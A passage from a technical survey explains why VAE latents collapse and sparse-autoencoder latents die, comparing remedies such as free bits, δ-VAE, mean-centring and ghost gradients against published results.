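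The cyclical schedule is sensitive to the rest of the training set-up, however. *A Surprisingly Effective Fix for Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Text* (Li, He and colleagues, 2019) reports that the default schedule gave a KL of 1.37 nats and a perplexity of 109.0 on the Penn Treebank, compared with a perplexity of 101.4 for an ordinary collapsed VAE. When they used plain stochastic gradient descent as the optimiser, the KL fell to zero.

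### Weakening the decoder

A decoder may ignore the code because the previous words are enough, so hiding some of those words should make the code more useful. Bowman and colleagues' word dropout replaces a random share of the previous words with a marker for an unknown word during training. On the Penn Treebank, word dropout and annealing together gave a KL of 2 nats, compared with zero when neither was used. With both, the loss on test sentences was 101 nats, slightly worse than the 100 nats of a language model without a code.

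They also tried the extreme case, a decoder that sees no previous words at all. The KL rose to 15 nats, and the code clearly helped, because the loss was 125 nats, against 135 for a language model that also saw no previous words. But this loss was still 24 nats worse than that of the VAE with a normal decoder and a nearly empty code. The weak decoder used the code mainly to recover information that a stronger decoder gets from the previous words.

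*Improved Variational Autoencoders for Text Modeling using Dilated Convolutions* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2017) offers finer control over the decoder's context. The decoder reads a limited window of earlier words, and its dilation, the spacing between the positions it reads, sets how far back the window reaches. The paper reports that a well-chosen range prevents collapse and improves both language modelling and classification with few labels. The designer then has to find a range short enough that the decoder still needs the code, but long enough that the model still fits the text well.

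### Free bits

Kingma, Salimans and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Variational Inference with Inverse Autoregressive Flow*, also trace collapse to early training, when the reconstruction term is weak and the prior is an attractive place for the encoder to settle. They avoid a schedule and change the loss itself. They divide the latents into groups and charge for group j only when its KL exceeds an allowance λ:

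loss = −E[log p(x | z)] + Σⱼ max(λ, average KLⱼ)

The average runs over the batch of inputs in each training step. Suppose a latent has a fixed standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +m for half the inputs and −m for the other half. Its KL is m²/2. The table shows what happens with an allowance of 0.5 nats.

| m | KL (nats) | Charge under free bits | Gradient of the charge | Gradient in an ordinary VAE |
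|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.605 | 0.605 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With free bits, the KL penalty has no gradient below m = 1, so only the reconstruction term moves the latent. Just above m = 1, the penalty's full gradient abruptly returns. Pelsmaeker and Aziz (2019) identify this jump as a weakness of the method in *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models*. Razavi and colleagues found free bits hard to optimise and sensitive to its settings.

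In the linear model, free bits also makes collapse unstable for any direction in which the data vary. The change in loss in the small-step calculation was w²/2s − vwm/s + βvm²/2, where the last term was the KL penalty. Within the allowance, that term disappears. Setting m = w/v then gives a change of −w²/2s, which is negative for any positive variance v, however large the noise.

This could preserve the rare feature from the earlier example, because encoding it takes an average of 0.019 nats, far below an allowance of 0.5. The allowance must be applied after averaging over inputs, since applying it to each input separately would penalise 18.5 of the 19 nats that the feature takes when it appears. However, trivial detail gets the same allowance as an important feature, and the loss favours one over the other only by how much it helps reconstruction.

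On CIFAR-10, Kingma, Salimans and colleagues found that allowances of 0.125 to 2 nats per group improved the fit by more than 0.1 bits per pixel. They also tried 4 and 8 nats, which did not improve it by that much.

### Pretraining the encoder

Li, He and colleagues reasoned that a decoder is more likely to use a code that is informative from the beginning. They first trained a text model as a plain autoencoder, with no KL term, then kept its encoder and attached a new decoder. With the ordinary VAE loss, this model collapsed as soon as both networks began to train together. Starting with an informative code is therefore not enough when the loss pulls the code back to the prior.

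They then combined pretraining with free bits, raising the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1 over the first ten epochs. The table gives their Penn Treebank results for models with 32 latents. "Per latent" means each latent has its own allowance, and "on the total" means all the latents share one.

| Model | Perplexity | Reconstruction loss (nats) | KL (nats) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
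| Language model without a code | 100.5 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 101.4 | 101.3 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Free bits per latent, target 3 | 100.5 | 99.9 | 3.0 | 32 |
| Free bits on the total, target 3 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Free bits per latent, target 7 | 104.1 | 99.0 | 6.7 | 32 |
| Free bits on the total, target 7 | 102.8 | 95.6 | 7.1 | 4 |
| Pretraining, ordinary loss | 102.3 | 101.5 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Pretraining and annealing | 97.7 | 99.7 | 1.0 | 2 |
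| Pretraining and free bits per latent, target 4 | 96.2 | 96.9 | 5.0 | 32 |
| Pretraining and free bits per latent, target 8 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 32 |

The combination outperformed the language model that had no code, which many remedies fail to do. Its codes were also more useful for other tasks. A linear classifier trained on the codes of only 100 labelled Yelp reviews predicted sentiment with 83.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 58.9 per cent using codes from the ordinary VAE and 78.4 per cent using codes from the plain autoencoder.

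The main drawback is an extra phase of training. The usual VAE loss also becomes a poor guide for choosing between models. At a target of 4, the loss was 101.9 nats, worse than the collapsed VAE's 101.3. But a closer estimate of the likelihood, using 1,000 sampled codes per sentence, put the model with the target of 4 ahead, at 100.1 nats against 101.2. Setting the target too high also makes the model worse. On SNLI, a collection of short sentences, a target of 9 gave a perplexity of 22.3, compared with 21.7 for the ordinary VAE.

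### A minimum KL by design

Razavi and colleagues' δ-VAE keeps the VAE loss and the strong decoder but restricts the encoder so that it can't match the prior. The restriction guarantees that the KL is at least a chosen number δ.

The simplest version fixes the encoder's standard deviation at, say, 0.5, while the prior's stays at 1. The KL of a latent is then at least 0.32 nats. The code can still be empty, because an encoder reaches this minimum if its mean is 0 for every input. But the encoder can now convey information with little additional KL. If the means instead follow a Gaussian with variance 0.75 across the data, the pooled codes match the prior exactly, and the code conveys 0.69 nats about the input while the KL rises by only 0.37 nats, to 0.69.

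For images and text, they use a sequence of latents, such as one set for each row of pixels. In the prior, each latent in the sequence is α times the previous one plus noise. The encoder draws the latents independently, so it can't reproduce these correlations. For a sequence of n steps, the KL of each dimension is at least

½[(n − 2) log(1 + α²) − log(1 − α²)]

The designer picks the minimum and solves for α. With 32 steps, α = 0.5 gives a minimum of 3.5 nats. The best results with very strong decoders came from encoders that receive only the current and later parts of the input, since the decoder already has the earlier parts. This restriction alone didn't prevent collapse.

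The δ-VAE learned an informative code, but the code did not improve its fit to the data. It reached 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 and 3.77 on small ImageNet photographs, the same as its decoder without a code. On a large collection of English sentences, it did slightly worse, at 3.58 nats per token against 3.55 for the decoder alone.

Much of the guaranteed KL also carried no information about individual images. After training, the researchers replaced the prior with one fitted to the pooled codes, without changing the encoder or decoder. On CIFAR-10, this cut the KL by more than half, or about 30 bits per image, with the same performance. By the identity given earlier, the part removed was a mismatch between the prior and the pooled codes.

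Another design places codes on a sphere and fixes how tightly the encoder concentrates around a chosen direction, which makes the KL constant. *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation* (2018) reproduced this model's reported reconstruction score, but the model generated poor sentences.

### Discrete codes and unused entries

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) presents the VQ-VAE, which replaces the Gaussian code with an entry from a codebook of K learned vectors. The encoder produces a vector, and the decoder receives the codebook entry nearest to it (*Hierarchical Quantized Representations for Script Generation*, 2018). The choice of entry has no gradient, so training passes the decoder's gradient straight back to the encoder's output.

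The encoder puts all its probability on one codebook entry. With a uniform prior over the K entries, the KL is therefore log K for every input. Because this term is constant, it has no gradient that would push the code towards an uninformative state, so the model can work with a powerful decoder.

Vector quantization can replace posterior collapse with a different kind of unused capacity. A codebook entry that is never the nearest never reaches the decoder, so training doesn't move it and it can stay unused permanently. Practitioners call this codebook collapse when it affects much of the codebook. The KL can't be used to detect it, because with 512 entries the KL is 6.24 nats per choice whatever the encoder does. If the encoder uses 64 entries equally often, the choice conveys at most log 64, or 4.16 nats, and if it picks the same entry for every input, the choice conveys nothing. The entropy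 of the entries' usage is a better measure because each input determines its entry, which makes the entropy equal to the information conveyed.

Unused codebook entries, like dead latents in an SAE, may simply mean that the codebook is larger than the data require. But the model may also have failed to use entries it could have used, for example by assigning two important kinds of input to the same entry.

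### Equalising the noise

Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, proposed a more recent remedy in July 2026. The paper traces collapse to two effects that appear as a latent's standard deviation σ approaches 1. The reconstruction gradient can fade faster than the KL gradient, and the sampling noise hides more of what the encoder computed. The remedy keeps the KL formula but reduces the noise that reaches the decoder:

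z = μ + σ^λ ε, with λ at least 1

Since σ is below 1, raising it to a higher power makes it smaller. A setting δ, unrelated to the one in δ-VAE, determines λ for each latent through the equation σ^(2λ) = 1 − 1/δ. At δ = 1.01, every latent with σ above 0.1 reaches the decoder with noise of about 0.1, unless λ hits its cap.

The number of active latents rose from 14 to 29 out of 30 on MNIST, and from 339 to all 512 on CIFAR-10. The most informative test used a strong decoder that predicts each pixel from earlier ones. The ordinary VAE and the λ-VAE had nearly the same loss, 3.52 and 3.49 bits per dimension, but the ordinary VAE had 134 active latents and the λ-VAE had 512. Demisse also measured how strongly the decoder's output responds to small changes in the code, and found a total six times higher for the λ-VAE. The λ-VAE's decoder therefore responded to the code, which a count of active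 latents can't establish.

The reported gains in fit are much less secure. On MNIST, the loss fell from 97.2 to 78.4 nats, but its noise penalty is based on the encoder's stated σ, and the decoder receives less noise than that. For a latent with σ = 0.6 at δ = 1.01, the loss adds 0.19 nats for the spread, while the KL for the noise actually used would add 1.81. If all 30 latents were like this, the loss would be 49 nats too low, far more than the reported gain of 19. The test figures appear to use the same loss, which isn't a valid bound on the likelihood.

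It is also unclear whether filling 29 latents on MNIST is an improvement, since the 128-latent VAE described earlier used only about 11. The method spreads information evenly over the latents, so it may use surplus capacity without recovering anything that was neglected. It can also harm generation. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, images decoded from random codes scored −2,167 at δ = 1.01 and −1,776 at the milder setting of 1.19 (higher is better). The milder setting still kept 29 of the 30 latents active.

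### A comparison with equal tuning

Researchers often tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with. Pelsmaeker and Aziz tuned every remedy with 25 rounds of automated search over its settings, then trained five models with the best settings found. All the models used the same strong decoder and were trained on the Penn Treebank.

They also tested directly whether the decoder uses its code. The decoder predicts each next word twice, once with the sentence's code and once with a random code from the prior. The accuracy gap is the difference in accuracy between the two predictions, in percentage points.

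| Remedy | Perplexity | KL (nats) | Active latents | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a code | 107.1 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary VAE | 105.7 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| KL annealing | 103.7 | 3.3 | 17 | 6.0 |
| Word dropout, gradually removed | 102.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Free bits | 101.9 | 5.0 | 14 | 5.8 |
| Minimum desired rate | 102.1 | 5.0 | 13 | 6.2 |
| Constant KL weight of 0.66 | 101.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 6.1 |
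| InfoVAE | 100.8 | 4.3 | 10 | 5.2 |

InfoVAE reduces the KL weight and adds a penalty that keeps the pooled codes close to the prior. Pelsmaeker and Aziz's minimum desired rate method requires the KL to exceed a target and continuously adjusts the KL weight to meet it. This avoids the jump in the gradient that occurs with free bits.

Apart from annealing and word dropout, the remedies performed about equally well. Their perplexities differed by little more than the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.4 to 0.8. Even a constant, lower KL weight did as well as more elaborate methods. The remedies differed mostly in how much tuning they needed. InfoVAE performed poorly without careful tuning, whereas free bits and the minimum desired rate have only one setting to choose, the target KL. Pelsmaeker and Aziz recommend the minimum desired rate for that reason.

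Word dropout improved perplexity by 3.2 points over the ordinary VAE but left the code empty, so a better fit doesn't prove that the model uses the code. On the larger Yahoo and Yelp collections, the minimum desired rate gave a slightly worse fit than the best published results for extra encoder updates (328.1 against 326.7 nats on Yahoo, and 357.5 against 355.9 on Yelp), but those updates slow training considerably.

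### When a positive KL means little

Most of these remedies aim to raise the KL, but a higher KL is not enough to show that they worked. Razavi and colleagues themselves call a positive KL only a necessary condition for a meaningful code. A positive KL means that the encoder's distribution differs from the prior, but the decoder may still make little use of the code, or the code may contain nothing of interest.

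The free-bits results in Li, He and colleagues' table show that a VAE can have more active latents but a code that helps reconstruction less. With a target of 7, both versions had a KL of about 7 nats. The version with one shared allowance used four latents and reduced the reconstruction loss by 5.6 nats compared with the ordinary VAE. The version with separate allowances used all 32 latents but reduced the loss by only 2.3 nats. A separate allowance for each latent leads the model to spread a little KL across all of them. Pelsmaeker and Aziz saw something similar when they gave the prior several peaks and held the KL at 5 nats. The number of active latents rose from 13 to 32, while perplexity stayed within 0.1 and the accuracy gap grew by 0.4 points.

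A higher KL can come with worse reconstruction. Li, He and colleagues trained a VAE on Yahoo with a cyclical schedule and got a KL of 2.83 nats, nearly all of it information about the input by their estimate. Its reconstruction loss was 333.8 nats, against 329.1 for the fully collapsed VAE. The training schedule probably caused some of the damage, because a second cyclical run with an almost empty code also did badly, at 332.7. Other remedies that raised the KL did improve reconstruction on Yahoo, and pretraining with free bits cut the loss to as little as 315.1.

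A code that reconstructs poorly can still be useful for a particular purpose. On Yelp, the codes from cyclical annealing gave 78.1 per cent accuracy on sentiment with 100 labels, compared with 65.6 per cent for the codes from extra encoder updates. In Razavi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, a higher KL generally helped a linear classifier recognise the object in a photograph. The best model encoded 92 bits per image and reached 68 per cent accuracy. But models with a better likelihood didn't reliably give better classification.

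Replacing the code with a random one tests whether the decoder uses the original code, and training a classifier on the code tests for a property the experimenter has already chosen. Both experiments measured averages over common cases. A code could improve next-word accuracy by six points and separate good reviews from bad ones, and still omit a feature that appears in one sentence in a thousand.

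## Why do latents in a sparse autoencoder die?

Large parts of an SAE's dictionary can go unused, even though an SAE has no prior for its latents to collapse to. Latents stay dead because gradient descent stops changing a latent's weights once it stops firing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, gives several reasons a latent may stop firing in the first place: poor initial weights, a sparsity penalty that is too strong early in training, and competition from latents that already capture the dominant patterns.

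### How a latent loses its gradient

For each latent, the encoder first computes a number called the pre-activation:

a = w · (x − b) + c

Here x is the network's activation, w and c are the latent's weights and bias, and b is an offset that all latents share. The ReLU function then outputs a if a is positive and 0 otherwise. The decoder multiplies this output, z, by the latent's dictionary direction and adds the result to the reconstruction.

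When a latent's pre-activation is negative, the ReLU sets its activation to 0. Slightly changing the latent's encoder weights or bias would still give 0, so the gradient for both is zero. The gradient for its dictionary direction is also zero, because the decoder multiplies that direction by the activation. The sparsity penalty adds no gradient either, since it depends only on the activation. If the pre-activation is negative on every input, training therefore leaves all the latent's own parameters unchanged. The offset shared by all latents still changes, however, and a large enough change can raise the pre-activation above zero. Ordinary ReLU networks have the same weakness, and *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) derives bounds on the probability that a whole network dies.

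A TopK SAE can also cause latents to die because it keeps only the k largest values after the ReLU and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and the pre-activations are 9, 7, 3 and −2, only the latents at 9 and 7 fire. The latent at 3 gets no gradient, just like the one at −2, and if it never ranks among the top two, it is dead. But it is easier to revive than the one at −2, because it will fire as soon as one of the top two drops below 3.

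Some latents that researchers count as dead do fire occasionally. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found such latents in SAEs with few active latents per input, even with an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. They fired far too rarely to avoid being counted as dead. The paper takes this as a sign that training had settled into poor local minima.

### A collapsed VAE latent is noisy, not silent

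*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (2018) describes collapsed VAE latents as filled with pure noise, which the decoder ignores. The decoder still receives a random number with variance 1 from each collapsed latent on every input. In the one-dimensional linear model from earlier, where the decoder outputs wz and w is now 0, the gradient for w on a single input is −xz/s. This is almost never zero, but it averages to zero because z is unrelated to x. If the encoder's mean starts to follow x even slightly, the average gradient is no longer zero and w starts to move.

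Lowering the KL weight or the noise far enough can therefore revive a collapsed VAE latent. A dead SAE latent's gradient stays at zero even when the sparsity penalty is zero, so lowering the penalty doesn't revive it.

### Activations with a large constant offset

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained identical SAEs on different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, an early language model, but 72 per cent died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein model, the share ranged from over 80 per cent in early layers to under 20 per cent in later ones. Since the SAEs were the same, these differences had to come from the activations.

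In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates have large values that hardly change between inputs. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on that coordinate gets +10 from it on every input and always fires, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires.

The general case starts from an untrained SAE, in which both biases are zero and w is a random direction of length 1. If μ is the average activation, the pre-activation splits into two parts:

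w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

The shift, w · μ, is the same for every input. Only the signal, w · (x − μ), depends on what the input contains. Their relative size is

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector.

In a space with m dimensions, the shift varies across latents with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√m, and the signal typically varies across inputs with a standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√m. Over N inputs, a Gaussian signal peaks at about C standard deviations, and C is 4.26 for N = 100,000. A latent is dead by ReLU if its shift is so negative that even this peak can't lift the pre-activation above zero. The number of dimensions cancels, which leaves

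share dead by ReLU = Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard Gaussian distribution that lies below t.

A TopK SAE sets a higher bar than zero. When γ is large, the k latents with the largest shifts win on nearly every input, and any other latent has to reach their level at least once to survive. With n latents, that level is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations of the shift, so

share dead by TopK = Φ(t − C/γ)

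With k = 64 and n = 8,192, t is 2.42. The share dead by TopK in this formula includes the latents dead by ReLU.

| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Φ(−1.42) = 8% | Φ(1.00) = 84% |
| 15 | Φ(−0.28) = 39% | Φ(2.14) = 98% |
| No limit | 50% | 99.2% |

On synthetic data, death rates rose with γ as predicted. In untrained SAEs tested on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic networks, the rank correlation between γ and the death rate was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. A rank correlation shows only that layers with higher γ tend to have more dead latents, but the predicted percentages were often close to the measured ones too. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both had a γ of about 15 and started with about 98 per cent of latents dead. The ReLU formula predicts too many deaths in some layers of ESM3, where rare inputs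 produce signals of eight standard deviations instead of the expected 4.26 and keep more latents alive.

The correlations depend on rescaling each activation to a standard size before computing γ. Without this step, the correlation reversed in one vision model. Rescaling is a reasonable choice because multiplying an activation by a positive number doesn't change which latents rank highest.

### Why training repairs so little

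An SAE could in principle remove the shift by learning to set b equal to μ. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on synthetic data with γ = 20. Latents that had a positive pre-activation but never ranked in the top k revived within about 200,000 training steps. The latents in the top k had first grown large to reconstruct μ, and when they shrank, others could enter. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations could revive only if b changed. When the researchers froze b, none of those latents revived.

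The offset b learns slowly for two reasons. First, the gradients for the encoder's weights grow with the size of the input, so the live latents can capture a large μ through small weight changes, but the gradient for b doesn't grow. Second, once the live latents reconstruct μ, little error remains to push b towards it. b covered 99 per cent of the distance to μ in about 120,000 steps when every latent was frozen, but only 87 per cent after a million steps of normal training. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after two million steps.

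Recovery also depends on the absolute size of μ. AlphaFold3 and the ESM3 layer with the same γ started out equally badly, but μ was 160 times larger in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, the dead share had fallen to 83 per cent on ESM3 and was still 98 per cent on AlphaFold3. (The 72 per cent quoted earlier must come from a different training run.)

AuxK, the auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error, doesn't solve this. It applies the ReLU before using the dead latents, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. As the winning latents shrink, some other latents also fall below zero and become dead by ReLU. AuxK does prevent most of these new deaths when γ is between about 10 and 20. When γ is 30 or above, it no longer prevents them, and most of the latents that are dead by ReLU were dead from the start.

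### Centring the activations first

Mean-centring remedies this by setting b to the average activation before training begins. On a middle layer of ESM3, about 75 per cent of latents were dead after ordinary training and about 25 per cent with AuxK. With mean-centring, the share stayed near zero throughout training. On AlphaFold3, mean-centring cut the share of latents dead at the start from 98 per cent to under 5 per cent.

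The type of average used for centring matters in a few networks. In one vision model, a few extreme activations distorted the ordinary mean so much that centring on it raised the initial share of dead latents from 58 to 92 per cent. Centring on the geometric median, which extreme values barely affect, reduced that share to zero. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median by default.

On ESM3, much of the unused capacity could have been put to use. SAEs were tested on 187 known biological concepts, and a concept counted as captured if at least one latent could identify it accurately. An ordinary SAE with 8,192 latents captured 73 concepts. A centred SAE of the same size captured 127, and a centred one with only 2,048 latents captured 100. Some of the gain may have come from latents that were already alive and no longer had to represent μ. Even so, the ordinary SAE missed many concepts that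 were present in the activations, despite having thousands of dead latents available.

The evidence for language models is weaker. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs with no dead latents on every language model on which they ran full training, but those models were small by current standards.

### Dictionary directions that are too alike

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to the limits of the encoder. For a fixed dictionary, an iterative solver could find the best sparse code for each activation. The SAE's encoder has to approximate that code in one step, with a linear layer and a ReLU. This is hard when dictionary directions are nearly parallel, because a small change in the input can require a large change in the code. If two active directions have a cosine of c, a change of one unit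 in the input can require a change of 1/√(1 − c) units in the code, which is 1 unit for perpendicular directions and 10 for a cosine of 0.99.

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that similar directions make the best code unstable, meaning that it can change steeply with small changes in the input. An encoder needs large weights to follow such steep changes, and training tends to keep weights moderate. In their account, training instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero, where they stay. This step from an unstable code to dead latents is plausible, but they don't prove it.

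Their alternative, the adaptive elastic net SAE, minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁ Σ uᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖²

The last term limits the best code's change to 1/(2√(2λ₂)) units per unit of input. This limit is about 35 in the largest experiment, which uses λ₂ = 0.0001. For a single pair of directions, the limit matters only if their cosine exceeds 0.999, although larger groups can reach it at lower pairwise cosines.

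The weight uᵢ depends on how active latent i is on average, compared with the most active 5 per cent. A latent with a hundredth of that activity receives the maximum penalty, ten times the base. The formula penalises frequently active latents less, although Chaudhry and colleagues partly attribute their results to penalising them more. A latent for a rare feature is therefore penalised more each time it fires, which could be a drawback for an auditor looking for unusual behaviour.

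They compared this SAE with a TopK SAE on two language models and on synthetic data in which any two true directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. FVE is the fraction of variance explained.

| Data | Active latents per input (approx.) | Dead, TopK | Dead, elastic net | FVE, TopK | FVE, elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
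| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The top two rows don't establish that similarity itself kills latents, even though all the methods worked reasonably well with unrelated directions in the synthetic data. Similar directions also give the data a large mean, because every input is then a sum of vectors that point roughly the same way. The recipe for the data implies a γ of about 9 for similar directions, compared with about 0.1 for unrelated ones. With 16 of 1,024 latents active, Simon and colleagues' TopK formula predicts that about 95 per cent are dead before training starts. The elastic net SAE has no TopK step, so the ReLU formula applies, and it predicts 32 per cent. Both figures are close to the observed ones.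 All the SAEs started with an offset of zero, so the experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from that of a large mean.

In the language model experiments, the TopK SAEs were trained without AuxK, a standard part of the method, so their death rates are probably higher than usual. They still reconstructed the activations better than the elastic net SAEs in every comparison. On Llama with about 32 active latents, the TopK SAE explained half of the variance with roughly 16,000 live latents, while the elastic net SAE explained a fifth with roughly 58,000. As with free bits in VAEs, more live latents didn't mean a more informative code.

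### Activations that vary in few directions

*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) links dead latents to the part of the network that the SAE reads. Language models alternate between attention blocks, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running vector called the residual stream. The researchers measured how evenly activations spread over the available directions using the effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions if the spread is perfectly even and 1 if all the variation lies along one line. The effective rank was about 60 per cent of the maximum for attention outputs and about 90 per cent for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

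Latents died much more often on attention outputs than on the residual stream. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, an SAE with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token lost 90 per cent of its latents on the attention output and 7 per cent on the residual stream. But effective rank can't be the only cause. In the residual stream, layers 15 and 23 have nearly the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634 out of 4,096), yet 46 per cent of latents died in layer 15 and 0.3 per cent in layer 23.

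Active Subspace Initialization starts every latent in the subspace where the activations vary most, usually the top 768 directions. In layer 15, with 50 active latents per token, it cut the number of dead latents from 16,144 to 4. AuxK did almost as well, leaving 55, although it had failed on activations with a large offset. The reconstruction error fell by only about 5 per cent, from 0.334 to 0.317, even though the number of live latents roughly doubled. The extra live latents therefore improved reconstruction little on average, but an average over all tokens could easily hide a few rare features.

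With a million latents, the new initialisation alone left more of them dead than AuxK did. Also replacing the usual optimiser, Adam, with SparseAdam brought the share of dead latents below 1 per cent, compared with 87 per cent for a plain TopK SAE. Adam scales each step using a running average of past squared gradients, which shrinks towards zero while a latent is inactive. With Wang and colleagues' settings, the first step after a long inactive period is about three times the learning rate, which can immediately make the latent inactive again. SparseAdam leaves a latent's running averages unchanged while it is inactive.

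These results leave open how low rank causes latents to die. Simon and colleagues found a mechanism in an extreme case, the genomic model Evo1, where 4 of 4,096 directions carry 99 per cent of the variance. Even after mean-centring, 73 per cent of latents were dead at the start, because TopK nearly always selected the few aligned with those directions. As they gradually evened out the variance across directions, the dead share fell steadily to zero. Variance in attention outputs is far less concentrated, so the same mechanism may explain only some of their dead latents.

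### Real and superficial resemblances to VAEs

Death from a large offset most resembles the lagging encoder in VAEs. In both cases a better solution exists, but one set of parameters learns too slowly to reach it, and faster-learning parameters remove the gradient it needs. A lagging VAE encoder falls behind during training, whereas most of these SAE latents are dead before the first step. *Aligned Training* (2026) adds evidence that latents often die because of how the SAE is trained. Constraining how the weights could move reduced the share of dead latents in ordinary ReLU SAEs on two small language models from about 20 per cent to almost none.

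The formula for γ describes a random starting point, so it doesn't indicate whether a latent would be useful. In a VAE, a latent below the noise threshold should stay unused, because that threshold describes the best solution under the loss. The formula and the threshold look similar only because each compares the variation in the data with something that can mask it.

Chaudhry and colleagues' explanation has a closer counterpart in the approximation gap, an encoder's inability to match the true posterior, which Melis and colleagues list as one cause of posterior collapse. They note that collapse reduces or removes this gap. Silencing an SAE latent would likewise make the encoder's task easier. The parallel holds in theory, but experiments so far don't show that this mechanism accounts for many dead latents.

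A linear VAE uses at most one latent per direction of variation, so it has surplus capacity when its data has fewer directions than it has latents. An SAE is meant to find many more features than directions, so low-rank activations don't necessarily have too few features for its latents. In the attention experiment, nearly all of the 32,768 latents came alive in activations with an effective rank of about 2,500.

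The sparsity penalty acts much like the KL weight. Simon and colleagues trained a centred SAE with no dead latents at the start, and with the strongest penalty about 80 per cent died during training. But the two penalties affect rare features differently. Under the loss ½‖x − x̂‖² + λz, the best activation for a single isolated feature is its strength minus λ, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.5, a feature of strength 10 should produce an activation of 9.5 whenever it appears, even if that is only once in 10,000 inputs. The linear VAE with a noise variance of 0.5 already drops the same feature when it appears once in 1,000 inputs.

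## Do the VAE remedies help sparse autoencoders?

Most methods for keeping SAE latents alive resemble a remedy for posterior collapse. But lowering the penalty can revive a collapsed VAE latent and not a dead SAE latent, so the resemblance can mislead. Some researchers have tested the comparison by building SAEs with a VAE's noise and KL term.

### Raising the sparsity penalty gradually

The nearest SAE equivalent of KL annealing is sparsity warm-up, in which the weight λ on the sparsity penalty starts at zero and rises during training. Both methods let a code form before the penalty reaches full strength. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes by the AI company's interpretability team, describes a recipe in which λ rises over the first 5 per cent of training. At the end of training, fewer than 1 per cent of latents were dead, meaning they had not fired on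 10 million samples.

The warm-up may not be the only reason there were few dead latents. The same recipe also initialized each latent's encoder weights to its dictionary direction and changed how the penalty measures activity, and the team had not tested every change separately. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) combined the warm-up with the new penalty for some of their comparison SAEs on GPT-4, and these also had few dead latents.

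Warming up the sparsity penalty could plausibly help. A new latent's dictionary direction is random, so firing usually makes the reconstruction worse and also incurs the penalty. Both effects push the latent's pre-activation down. In February 2024, Anthropic blamed the penalty for killing latents before they learned a useful direction. Warm-up removes the penalty's pressure while latents are learning those directions, but it can't revive a latent that has already died.

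KL annealing often stops helping once the KL weight reaches 1. Sparsity warm-up should help for longer, because a latent that has learned an isolated feature stronger than λ keeps firing after the penalty reaches full strength, however rare the feature is.

A later recipe, in the January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), raises λ throughout training and sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input. In an SAE with a million latents, each one then fires on about one input in 100 at the start. This is similar to combining a pretrained VAE encoder with annealing, because the code is in use from the start and the penalty rises later. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty to warm up, so it needs other methods.

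### Giving dead latents a gradient

Resampling gives dead latents new weights partway through training, usually chosen to point towards inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Like pretraining a VAE's encoder, it changes a latent's starting point without changing the loss. Pretraining was not enough in VAEs, because the pretrained code collapsed again under the ordinary loss. Similarly, Anthropic reported in January 2024 that very large SAEs could easily have more than half their latents dead even with resampling.

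The same update recommended a replacement called ghost gradients. During training, the method marks a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for 2 million tokens, and then adds a term to the loss in the following steps:

1. Compute the error that the live latents leave, x − x̂.
2. Run the SAE again with only the dead latents, replacing the ReLU with an exponential function.
3. Scale the result to half the length of the error.
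4. Measure the squared difference between the error and the scaled result, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

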